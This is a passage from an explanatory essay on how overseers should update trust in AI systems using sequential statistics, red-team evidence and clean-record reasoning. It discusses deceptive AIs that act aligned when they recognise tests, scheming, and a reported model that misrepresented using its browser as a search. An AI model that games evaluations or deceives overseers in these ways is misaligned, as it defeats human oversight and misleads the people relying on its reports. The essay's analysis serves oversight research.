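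Among a large number of misaligned AIs, then, the average odds stay at the prior odds, even though most of the AIs' odds fall towards zero. Suppose the person stops updating each AI's odds when they first reach 99. This doesn't change the average, since further results would have left those odds the same on average. If a fraction q of the AIs have reached 99, they contribute at least 99q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. The average is 1, so q can't be more than 1/99.

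This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies it to the odds between two hypotheses, as here. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it in terms of gambling. A gambler bets each round that the AI is aligned, at prices that would be fair if it were misaligned. If he bets optimally, each result multiplies his money by its likelihood ratio. If the AI is misaligned, the game is fair, and he has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever turning $1 into $99.

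The word "ever" matters because a person who oversees an AI looks at the record after every round and stops checking when she is satisfied. This habit can invalidate an ordinary significance test, because researchers who keep adding data and retesting until the result is significant will find effects that don't exist. Ramdas and colleagues mention a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. The person in the running example can look as often as she likes, since the bound covers every round in which she might have stopped.

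The bound is close to the true figure for some cutoffs and loose for others. It is possible to calculate the exact rates for the running example by counting the records that reach each cutoff for the first time:

| Cutoff | Average rounds with an aligned AI | Bound on false trust | Exact rate of false trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.95 | 4.23 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 6.55 | 1.0% | 0.59% |
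| 0.999 | 9.63 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gap between the bound and the actual chance of false trust. Here, an aligned AI is certain to reach the cutoff eventually, so the whole gap comes from overshoot, when the odds jump past the cutoff. Two good results take the odds to exactly 9, so most misaligned AIs that reach a cutoff of 0.9 land exactly on it, and the bound is nearly exact. At a cutoff of 0.99, the odds usually jump well past 99, for example to 243. A misaligned AI is less likely to reach 243 than 99, so false trust is rarer than the bound allows.

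By the exact rates, if half of 1,000 AIs are misaligned, all 500 aligned ones eventually reach a cutoff of 0.99, and so do about 3 of the misaligned ones. More than 99% of the AIs that the person comes to rely on are therefore aligned, as a belief of 0.99 should imply.

All this protects her against luck, but not against being wrong about the success rates. If misaligned AIs actually succeed more than 30% of the time, the odds she assigns to such an AI being aligned rise on average, and false trust can be much more common than the bound allows.

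### Wald's sequential test

Watching until the odds reach a cutoff is half of a well-known statistical test. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the theory of deciding between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester computes the likelihood ratio for all the observations so far. She accepts one hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper cutoff, accepts the other if it falls to a lower cutoff, and otherwise takes another observation.

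The tester chooses the cutoffs to suit the errors she can tolerate. If α is the acceptable rate of false trust and β is the acceptable rate of giving up on an aligned AI, then Wald's approximate cutoffs are

upper = (1 − β)/α, lower = β/(1 − α)

For α = 1% and β = 10%, the upper cutoff is 90 and the lower cutoff is about 0.1. Starting from even odds, the person starts relying on the AI after five good results in a row and drops it after two bad results in a row. The lower cutoff saves her a lot of checking. With it, she drops 78% of misaligned AIs within three rounds, whereas without it she might keep checking a misaligned AI forever. However, it also makes her sometimes drop an aligned AI.

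*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) also describes the version of the test with no lower cutoff. The averages above assume this version, in which the person never gives up on an AI and eventually relies on every aligned one.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, gives the example of telling a success rate of 5% from one of 17%, with error rates of at most 5% and 10%. A fixed-length test needs 57 observations, while Wald's sequential test needs 30 or 31 on average.

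Software testers can use the same method on AI agents, for which every trial costs money. *AgentAssay* (2026) considers an agent that should pass 90% of its tests and asks whether its pass rate has dropped to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109, while Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent's pass rate is still 90%. Even that is far more than the 6 or 7 rounds in the running example, because rates of 90% and 80% are much harder to tell apart than 90% and 30%.

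A supervisor can also use Wald's test to decide when to withdraw trust. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply a version of it to an agent's steps within a single task. Another model scores each step, and their method raises an alarm once the scores look sufficiently more like those of a failing run than those of a successful one. They limit the rate of false alarms, which are successful runs flagged as failures. A supervisor more worried about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses and limit those instead, as they point out. Because the true probabilities are unknown, they estimate the likelihood ratio from past runs, and a few hundred were enough in their experiments. On one dataset, stopping flagged runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model).

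Wald's test is proven to be the fastest only when the true success rate is one of the two rates the tester has in mind. If the true rate lies between them, the test can take longer than one with a fixed number of observations. Lehmann gives a case in which Wald's test needs 170 observations on average and the fixed test needs 160. In the running example, the difficult case is an AI that succeeds about 64% of the time. Its good and bad results cancel out on average, so the person may check for a long time before the running total reaches either cutoff. An AI with good intentions and mediocre skills, which the two-type model leaves out, could easily have a success rate like this.

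### Weighing delay against false trust

A higher cutoff makes false trust rarer and reliance later. How to balance the two depends on whether the person can change her mind.

In the running example, she sees every result whether or not she relies on the AI, so she learns nothing extra by waiting. The cutoff from the payoffs, which is 0.75 when a check lowers her payoff by 0.5, is therefore right in every round, and she has no reason to add a safety margin. About 32% of misaligned AIs reach that cutoff at some point, mostly because 30% of them do well in the first round. These mistakes don't justify a higher cutoff, because the payoffs already include the resulting losses and she goes back to checking as soon as the results turn bad.

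Some decisions are harder to reverse. A company might remove the review step from its release process and reassign the reviewers, or give an agent access to accounts that it could quickly empty. Suppose the person starts from a prior of 0.5 and never resumes checking once she stops. A higher cutoff then means she does more checks if the AI is aligned, but is less likely to end up trusting it if it is misaligned. Let W be the loss from permanently trusting a misaligned AI instead of continuing to check it, with the loss from one check as the unit.

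Raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1.38 rounds on average with an aligned AI and lowers false trust by 7 percentage points. Since the two types are equally likely, this is worthwhile if 0.07 × W is more than 1.38, that is, if W is more than about 20 checks. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

| Change in the cutoff | Extra rounds with an aligned AI | Fall in false trust (percentage points) | Worthwhile if W is above |
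|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 1.38 | 7.0 | 20 checks |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2.32 | 2.9 | 80 checks |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 3.08 | 0.54 | 570 checks |

If a wrong decision is as bad as having to make 300 checks, 0.99 is the best of these four cutoffs. Each step up to a higher cutoff adds a few rounds but prevents less false trust than the step before, so only a very large loss from a wrong decision justifies the last step.

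Lehmann solves a more general version of the problem, in which each observation has a cost and each of the two possible wrong decisions has its own loss. The best rule is to keep observing while belief lies between two cutoffs, which depend on the costs and losses but not on the prior. Money already spent on observations can't be recovered, so a person who has reached a belief of 0.8 after ten rounds faces the same choice as someone who started at 0.8, and the same cutoffs must suit both. The prior does affect how many rounds it takes to reach a cutoff.

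When observations aren't worth making, Lehmann's two cutoffs merge into one. It equals the loss from wrongly accepting a hypothesis divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly rejecting it. If the hypothesis is that the AI is aligned, the cutoff is L/(G + L), the break-even formula for a person who can't check.

### When the cutoff is at or below the prior

If the prior is at or above the cutoff, the formula for the starting round gives zero or a negative number, and reliance begins at round 0, before the AI has done anything. This happens in the running example without the option to check, where the prior is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.4.

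*AI Alignment as a Game* includes a simulation with exactly these numbers. Three AIs each do 30 tasks, and the human updates her belief after every one:

| AI | Chance of a good result | Rate the human expects from a misaligned AI | First trusted at round | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, aligned | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Deceptive, misaligned | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.355 |
| Corrigible (accepts correction), aligned | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.000 |

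The human trusts all three AIs at round 0, including the deceptive one, although her belief in that one ends below the cutoff. The starting round can't be used to tell the AIs apart because it depends only on the prior and the cutoff, and it would also be round 0 for an AI that went on to fail all 30 tasks.

The final beliefs do depend on the results, but an AI with better results can end up less trusted. The deceptive AI produced 25 good results and 5 bad ones, and the human's final belief was 0.355. The honest AI produced 21 good results and 9 bad ones, and her final belief was 0.996. She expected a deceptive AI to succeed 85% of the time, so its successes barely changed her belief, while each success by the honest AI tripled the odds.

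The bound on false trust doesn't rule anything out here either. It equals the prior odds of 1 divided by the cutoff odds of 2/3, which is 1.5, and a probability can never exceed 1. The person relies on every misaligned AI for some period.

That can still be a sensible choice for a person who can't check, since relying on the AI at a belief of 0.5 leaves her better off on average than not using it. Her protection is that she can stop relying on the AI after a bad result. With the running example's rates, one bad result in the first round takes her belief below the cutoff, and 70% of misaligned AIs produce one in that round. By the end of the second round, she has stopped relying on 91% of misaligned AIs at least once. She also stops relying on an aligned AI after the first round 10% of the time.

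All of that depends on her seeing the results after she starts relying on the AI. If she can't see them and starts at round 0, she decides on the prior alone, and her belief stays at 0.5 whatever the AI does.

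## How the strength and quality of the evidence change the starting round

An aligned AI in the running example takes only about 6 rounds to reach a cutoff of 0.99 because it gives good results much more often than a misaligned one (90% of the time versus 30%). Suppose instead that the misaligned AI gives good results 85% of the time and the person knows this. A good result then multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds.

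On the logarithmic scale, a good result adds 0.057 and a bad one subtracts 0.405, so one failure cancels about seven successes. An aligned AI's total rises on average by

0.9 × 0.057 − 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.011

per round, compared with 0.79 before. From a prior of 0.5, the total still has to rise by 4.60, which now takes about 420 rounds.

The wait also becomes harder to predict. Roughly one aligned AI in six reaches the cutoff within 200 rounds, and about one in twelve needs more than 800. The shortest possible wait is 81 good results in a row, which happens for about one aligned AI in 5,000.

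### Relative entropy

Statisticians call this average gain the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two types' results. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each possible result's likelihood ratio, then average these logarithms over the results that an aligned AI actually produces. If an aligned AI succeeds with probability a and a misaligned one with probability b, it is

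a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Relative entropy measures how quickly an aligned AI's record becomes distinguishable from a misaligned AI's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when each result is equally likely from either type, in which case the person learns nothing about which type the AI is, however long she watches.

| Misaligned AI's rate of good results | Average gain per round | Average rounds to reach 0.99 |
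|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 125 |
| 0.85 | 0.011 | 420 |
| 0.89 | 0.0005 | 8,800 |

When the two success rates are close, halving the gap between them makes the wait roughly four times as long. The cutoff affects the wait much less. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the wait about 1.5 times as long, whereas raising the misaligned AI's success rate from 0.3 to 0.85 makes it about 70 times as long.

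The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, is a poor guide to how much evidence a test provides. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. Each independent failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9, so three failures move even odds past 99 to 1. If the attack still worked 90% of the time on unsafe models but also worked 85% of the time on safe ones, each failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and it would take twelve failures to pass 99 to 1.

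### Rare harm

Many of the failures people worry about most are rare. Suppose a misaligned AI does serious damage in one task in 1,000, an aligned AI never does, and the two otherwise work equally well. Each task without damage then multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by 1/0.999, which adds about 0.001 to the log odds. To get from a belief of 0.5 to 0.99, the person needs about 4,600 such tasks in a row. At ten tasks a day, that takes around fifteen months.

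The number of clean tasks required is about 4.6 divided by the rate of damage, so a damage rate of one task in a million would require 4.6 million clean tasks. Kaur's calculation gives almost the same result as this formula. A model that does harm once in 1,000 tests would have to take about 4,600 tests before its chance of passing them all fell below 1%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit had only 2,100 prompts.

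Smaller suites are still informative about common harms. A model that does harm in 1% of tests has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, so a clean result raises belief from 0.5 to 0.995. If the rate is 0.1%, the model has a 59% chance of passing, and a clean result raises belief only to 0.63.

If an aligned AI also does damage by accident, once in 2,000 tasks, the person has to tell two small rates of damage apart, and the average wait rises to about 30,000 tasks.

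A cutoff of 0.99 is very demanding for harm this rare, though. With a gain of 3 and no option to check, it implies that a misaligned AI causes an average loss of 297 per task. If one task in 1,000 is damaging, that task would have to cause a loss of about 300,000. If the loss is 30,000 instead, the average falls to 27, the cutoff falls to 0.9, and about 2,200 clean tasks are enough. If the loss is less than about 3,000, relying on even a misaligned AI gives a net gain on average, so the person needs no evidence.

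Testers can also learn more from each test than whether the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives a model the same query many times, measures the small probability of a bad answer, and extrapolates to a much larger number of queries. A tester could use 100 failed jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) to forecast whether any of 10,000 similar ones would work. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in real use.

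### A misjudged likelihood

So far the person has known how often a misaligned AI succeeds. This is probably the hardest number for her to know, since she may never have watched an AI she knew to be misaligned.

Suppose she assumes that a misaligned AI gives good results 30% of the time, when the true rate is 85%, and the AI she is working with is misaligned. She still adds 1.10 for every good result and subtracts 1.95 for every bad one. Because 85% of the results are good, her total rises by an average of 0.64 per round, and she comes to trust the AI in about 7 rounds. An aligned AI would have taken about 6.

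The bound on false trust also fails. It caps a misaligned AI's chance of reaching the 0.99 cutoff at 1%, but only if that AI's odds stay level on average from round to round. Here they grow on average by a factor of 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 1/7, or about 2.6, per round, and every misaligned AI of this kind eventually reaches the cutoff.

A person who underestimates how often a deceptive AI gives good results can become surer of the wrong answer as she sees more evidence. In the simulation in *AI Alignment as a Game*, the human knew that the deceptive AI gave good results 85% of the time, and her belief ended up below the cutoff after 25 good results and 5 bad ones. Someone who assumed a rate of 30% would have concluded from the same results that the odds were about 50 million to 1 in the AI's favour.

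Smaller errors in her assumed rate also let more misaligned AIs reach the cutoff. If the true rate is 50%, about 13% of them reach it, compared with 0.59% when her assumed rate is correct. If the true rate is above about 64%, all of them do.

She can protect herself by assuming the highest success rate she considers plausible for a misaligned AI. If she assumes 85% and the true rate is 30%, the bound on false trust still holds, but she takes about 420 rounds to trust an aligned AI. She could instead split her belief in misalignment equally between the two rates. An aligned AI's results would then nearly rule out the 30% version within a few rounds, but ruling out the 85% version would bring the total to about 360 rounds, which is hardly better. The wait depends mostly on the plausible misaligned AI that is hardest to distinguish from an aligned one.

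### Tasks that are nearly the same

The running example treats each round as independent. But if an engineer asks an agent for five almost identical web endpoints, the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Suppose the agent handles all five in the same way 80% of the time, so that they succeed or fail together, and that otherwise the results are independent. An aligned AI then gets all five right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or 0.84, and a misaligned one with probability 0.24. Five good results therefore multiply the odds that the agent is aligned by about 3.5, whereas five independent ones would multiply them by 243. If the person starts with a belief of 0.5, it should rise to 0.78, but if she treats the results as independent, it will rise to 0.996 and she will start relying on the agent.

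For large test suites, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If tests come in groups of m similar ones and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then n tests are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a slight correlation matters. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand tests are worth 294, and the 4,600 clean tasks needed for harm at one in 1,000 become about 15,600. (Kaur notes that the correction is only approximate, but correlation always makes a clean record weaker evidence.)

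Red-teamers can make the same mistake with attacks. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different tester or a different random seed.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

When both types of AI do a task equally well, the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the person's belief. If nine tasks in ten are like this and the tenth is a hard one with the running example's rates, the average gain per task falls to a tenth of its former value, and the average wait rises from 6 tasks to about 58.

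If she treats every success as a success on a hard task, five in a row raise her belief past 0.99, even though there is a 59% chance that none of the five tasks was hard. This is a problem for anyone who builds trust in an agent on routine work and then gives it something difficult.

Published safety tests have a similar weakness. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the rate of harm on another set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of test prompts with 9,089 questions from real users, and the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

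### When the model changes

Developers replace their models every few months, and the old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Eleven of the rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

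In the simple model, an update can be a chance that the AI's type is drawn again. Suppose that with probability 0.8 the new version has the same type as the old one, and that otherwise it is a fresh draw with the original prior of 0.5. A person who had reached 0.99 should drop to

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892

With the evidence in the running example, three good results bring her belief back above the cutoff. When misaligned AIs succeed 85% of the time, an aligned AI needs about 230 rounds on average to bring it back above the cutoff. A developer who releases an update every 100 rounds would usually replace the model before then.

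Immediately after such an update, her belief can't be above 0.9, no matter how long the record is. If her cutoff is 0.99, she should therefore go back to checking every time the model changes.

Results from an older model still give some evidence about a new one. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour by running it on real conversations with an older model, and they fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows in advance which kinds of misbehaviour will change that much.

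### Behaviour in tests and in use

The person in the running example watches the AI at work, but much of the real evidence about AI systems comes from tests that developers run before release. There is now a good deal of research on how well those tests predict a model's behavior after release.

Williams and colleagues compared two methods of predicting how a new model's rates of misbehaviour would change. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other, which they call deployment simulation, took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time and the simulations 92% of the time. If each method is equally accurate for rises and falls, a forecast from the difficult prompts multiplies the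 odds of the predicted direction by about 1.2, and a forecast from the simulations multiplies them by 11.5. Both methods use real prompts, so the difference in accuracy probably comes largely from how the testers chose them.

The simulations were sometimes far off. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

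Models can also often tell that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. Standard tests can be even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from standard tests and 5.4% of those from real use. It relied mostly on giveaways such as exam-style questions.

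A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence only if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose a misaligned AI behaves like an aligned one whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise succeeds 30% of the time. If it recognises half of the tests, its overall success rate across the tests rises to 60%, and an aligned AI needs about 20 tests to reach the cutoff instead of 6. If it recognises eleven in twelve, its overall success rate is 85%, and an aligned AI needs 420 tests.

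That calculation assumes that each test gives the model a new chance to slip up. If some misaligned models behave perfectly in every test, more tests eventually stop helping. If half of them do, good results can at most double the odds of alignment, however many there are, so belief that starts at 0.5 never gets above 0.67. Testing alone can raise it to 0.99 only if at most about one misaligned model in 99 behaves this way. Kaur similarly argues that if all of a model's answers depend on one policy it adopts once it suspects a test, the answers together can't carry more information than that policy does. Tests answered this way are in effect near-identical tasks.

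It is unclear how many models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" (a difference in how often they obeyed requests depending on the setting) of more than 1%. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's remarks about being in a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. Other experiments change a model's internal signals to make it more or less aware of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect on safety-related behaviour varies in size and direction between models, so a person can't apply one standard discount to every test result.

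### Internals and stated reasoning

Someone who distrusts a model's behaviour in tests can look at how the model produces it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

A probe's reading of a model and the model's written outputs don't always agree. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs showed no sign that the model thought it was in a test, and whether an output showed such a sign had little to do with the probe's reading (the correlation was below 0.19). A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Frequent mentions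 of being tested are more informative, and Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because of them.

People rarely put a number on how far such evidence should move them, but the forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* does. Scheming here means doing well in training as a strategy for protecting long-term goals. The author might have guessed in 2022 that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold had about a 25% chance of being schemers. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 have since reasoned at length without showing signs of scheming in ordinary training. The author lowered the estimate to about 15%, partly because these models' reasoning seems to stay close to the mostly harmless human text they learned from.

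The odds against scheming rose from 3 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. A single good result in the running example provides stronger evidence than this. Reaching 0.99 would take five more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. The number is also one person's judgement, and a reply to the post disputes part of its basis. The reply describes an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about how testers would score it. The author conceded that the claim should be limited to regular training environments, since the reply's examples came from tests designed to tempt the model.

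### Can the evidence be made strong?

On an optimistic view, weak evidence comes mostly from badly chosen tests, which people can improve. Three independent runs of a discriminating attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. Testers can measure how discriminating an attack is by trying it on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result.

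Tests can also become harder to recognise. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the agent's tools. With enough background information, the simulated runs were so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time. Developers can look for remaining problems by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison but warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

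In the pessimistic case, the model being tested recognises tests, but the unsafe model that testers use for comparison doesn't. Testers will then misjudge the likelihood again and overestimate how much a clean result is worth, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the test results. Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the reasoning is legible and complete, and Williams and colleagues list several ways this could change.

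Making tests more realistic also has limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details. Testers also can't replay real conversations for work that nobody has yet given to an AI.

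The optimists seem to be right about common misbehaviour in ordinary use, where a developer can check forecasts against what happens after release. The pessimistic case is stronger for rare and serious harm. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The model is also most likely to recognise that it is being tested when the stakes are high. Tests therefore provide the least evidence about tasks that could cause such harm, even though these tasks have the highest cutoffs and require the most evidence.

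## How the prior changes the starting round

When results provide so little evidence, the round at which a person starts relying on an AI depends mostly on what she believed at the outset. On the logarithmic scale, the prior sets where her running total starts. A prior of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so the total starts at 1.39. A prior of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, so it starts at −1.39. The cutoff is the same for both people, and each good result raises their totals by the same amount, so the person with the higher prior needs fewer good results to reach it.

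With a cutoff of 0.95 (2.94 on this scale), people with different priors need these numbers of good results in a row:

| Prior | Success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 | Success rates of 0.9 and 0.85 | Harm once in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 28 | 1,558 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 52 | 2,943 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 76 | 4,329 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 132 | 7,536 |

The success rates are those of an aligned and a misaligned AI, and in the last column only a misaligned AI does harm.

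Few aligned AIs produce runs as long as those in the third column. At a success rate of 0.9, only about 5% of them start with 28 good results in a row. When failures are included, the average waits in that column are about 145, 270 and 400 rounds for the first three priors.

### The prior against the evidence

The table follows a simple rule. For two people with the same cutoff, both still below it,

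gap between starting rounds = difference in log odds / evidence per round

Priors of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by 2.77 in log odds. With strong evidence, a good result adds 1.10, so the starting rounds are about 2.5 apart (2 in the table, because rounds are whole numbers). With weak evidence, a good result adds 0.057, and the gap is 48 rounds. For the rare harm, it is about 2,770 tasks. The same disagreement hardly matters when evidence is strong, but it could last for months when the harm is rare.

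The cutoff doesn't appear in the rule. If a company raises it from 0.95 to 0.99, the optimist and the sceptic both wait longer by the same amount, apart from rounding. The rule fails only when someone starts at or above the cutoff. *AI Alignment as a Game* includes an exercise in which readers rerun its simulation with priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The cutoff in that simulation is 0.4, so a person with either of the two higher priors relies on the AI from round 0, and a person with a prior of 0.2 starts after one good result.

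The optimist's odds start out 16 times the sceptic's, and more evidence never changes that ratio because every result multiplies both by the same factor. After five good results in the running example, the optimist's odds are 972 to 1 (a belief of 0.999) and the sceptic's are about 61 to 1 (a belief of 0.984). These beliefs look almost the same, but with a cutoff of 0.99 only the optimist relies on the AI.

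The optimist's earlier start carries a risk if the AI is misaligned. With a cutoff of 0.95, the probability of trusting a misaligned AI is at most 21% for the optimist and at most 1.3% for the sceptic.

### An unknown failure rate

Many people would find it easier to estimate how often an agent fails than how often a misaligned agent would succeed. They can drop the two types and treat the failure rate as an unknown number between 0 and 1. The prior is then a probability distribution over the possible rates.

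A uniform prior spreads belief evenly, so it gives a 1% chance to rates below 1% and a 50% chance to rates below 50%. An agent with failure rate x completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so a clean record quickly makes high rates implausible. After n clean tasks, the probability that the rate is below r is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹

With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% first reaches 95% after 298 clean tasks. The number of tasks needed is roughly 3 divided by the target rate, so a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

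Statisticians often represent other starting beliefs with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of imagined past failures and successes. Each real failure or success adds one to the matching count. The expected failure rate is the failure count divided by the sum of both counts. The uniform prior is the case with one imagined failure and one imagined success.

| Imagined failures | Imagined successes | Expected failure rate at the start | Clean tasks needed |
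|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 298 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 471 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 290 |
| 5 | 45 | 10% | 864 |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 200 |

A real failure increases the number of clean tasks a person needs by as much as an imagined one. A person with a uniform prior who sees one failure needs 471 clean tasks, for a total of 472. Someone who started with an extra imagined failure also needs 471 clean tasks.

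The third and fourth rows have the same expected failure rate, but one person needs almost three times as many clean tasks as the other. The person with 10 imagined observations is mostly guessing, so she changes her mind sooner than the person with 50, who holds her view firmly. To predict when people will start relying on an agent, we therefore need to know both what failure rate they expect and how much experience they think that estimate is worth.

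A uniform prior has a mean failure rate of 50%, so it is less neutral than it may sound. The 298 clean tasks raise the odds of a rate below 1% from 1:99 to 19:1, the same change that a person with a prior of 0.01 needed in the first table. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone who claims to know nothing, is equivalent to starting with half a failure and half a success, and it requires only about 190 clean tasks. When a record contains no failures, the choice between two "ignorant" priors can therefore change the number of clean tasks required by about a third.

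### What safety engineers learned about clean records

Engineers met this problem long before anyone worried about AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test could show about software in aircraft, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They started with a prior that favours no failure rate over any other. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

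t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is about 9%, and its chance of lasting another million is about 0.1%. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also work backwards from the conclusion. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to give a system an even chance of lasting a million hours after it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. To do so, she must already have given it a 45.8% chance before the test. The test raised her confidence by about four percentage points, so most of her confidence came from the prior.

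They doubted that anyone could justify priors strong enough for the most demanding requirements. One alternative is to require less of the software. They cited British nuclear industry guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, an engineer who limits what an agent can access reduces the loss from a misaligned agent. This lowers the cutoff for relying on the agent, and may be quicker than collecting thousands of clean results.

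### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most people couldn't defend a complete prior, such as 5 imagined failures and 45 imagined successes, but they might be able to defend a single statement, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that statement and assumes the worst case for everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an early version of this method, based on the view that people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty.

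The assessor first writes down the prior beliefs she can defend, which act as constraints. Many priors are consistent with them, and in principle she updates each one on the system's record and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Theorems identify the worst prior, which is the one that gives this lowest confidence, so she doesn't have to search for it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst prior doesn't represent what the assessor believes. She believes the constraints, and the worst prior is a cautious reading of them.

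Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose that a developer aims for a car 100 times safer, and that an assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The number of fatality-free miles she needs depends on how confident she was, before any road testing, that the developer had met its goal:

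| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Conservative, prior confidence of 0.9 | 69 million |
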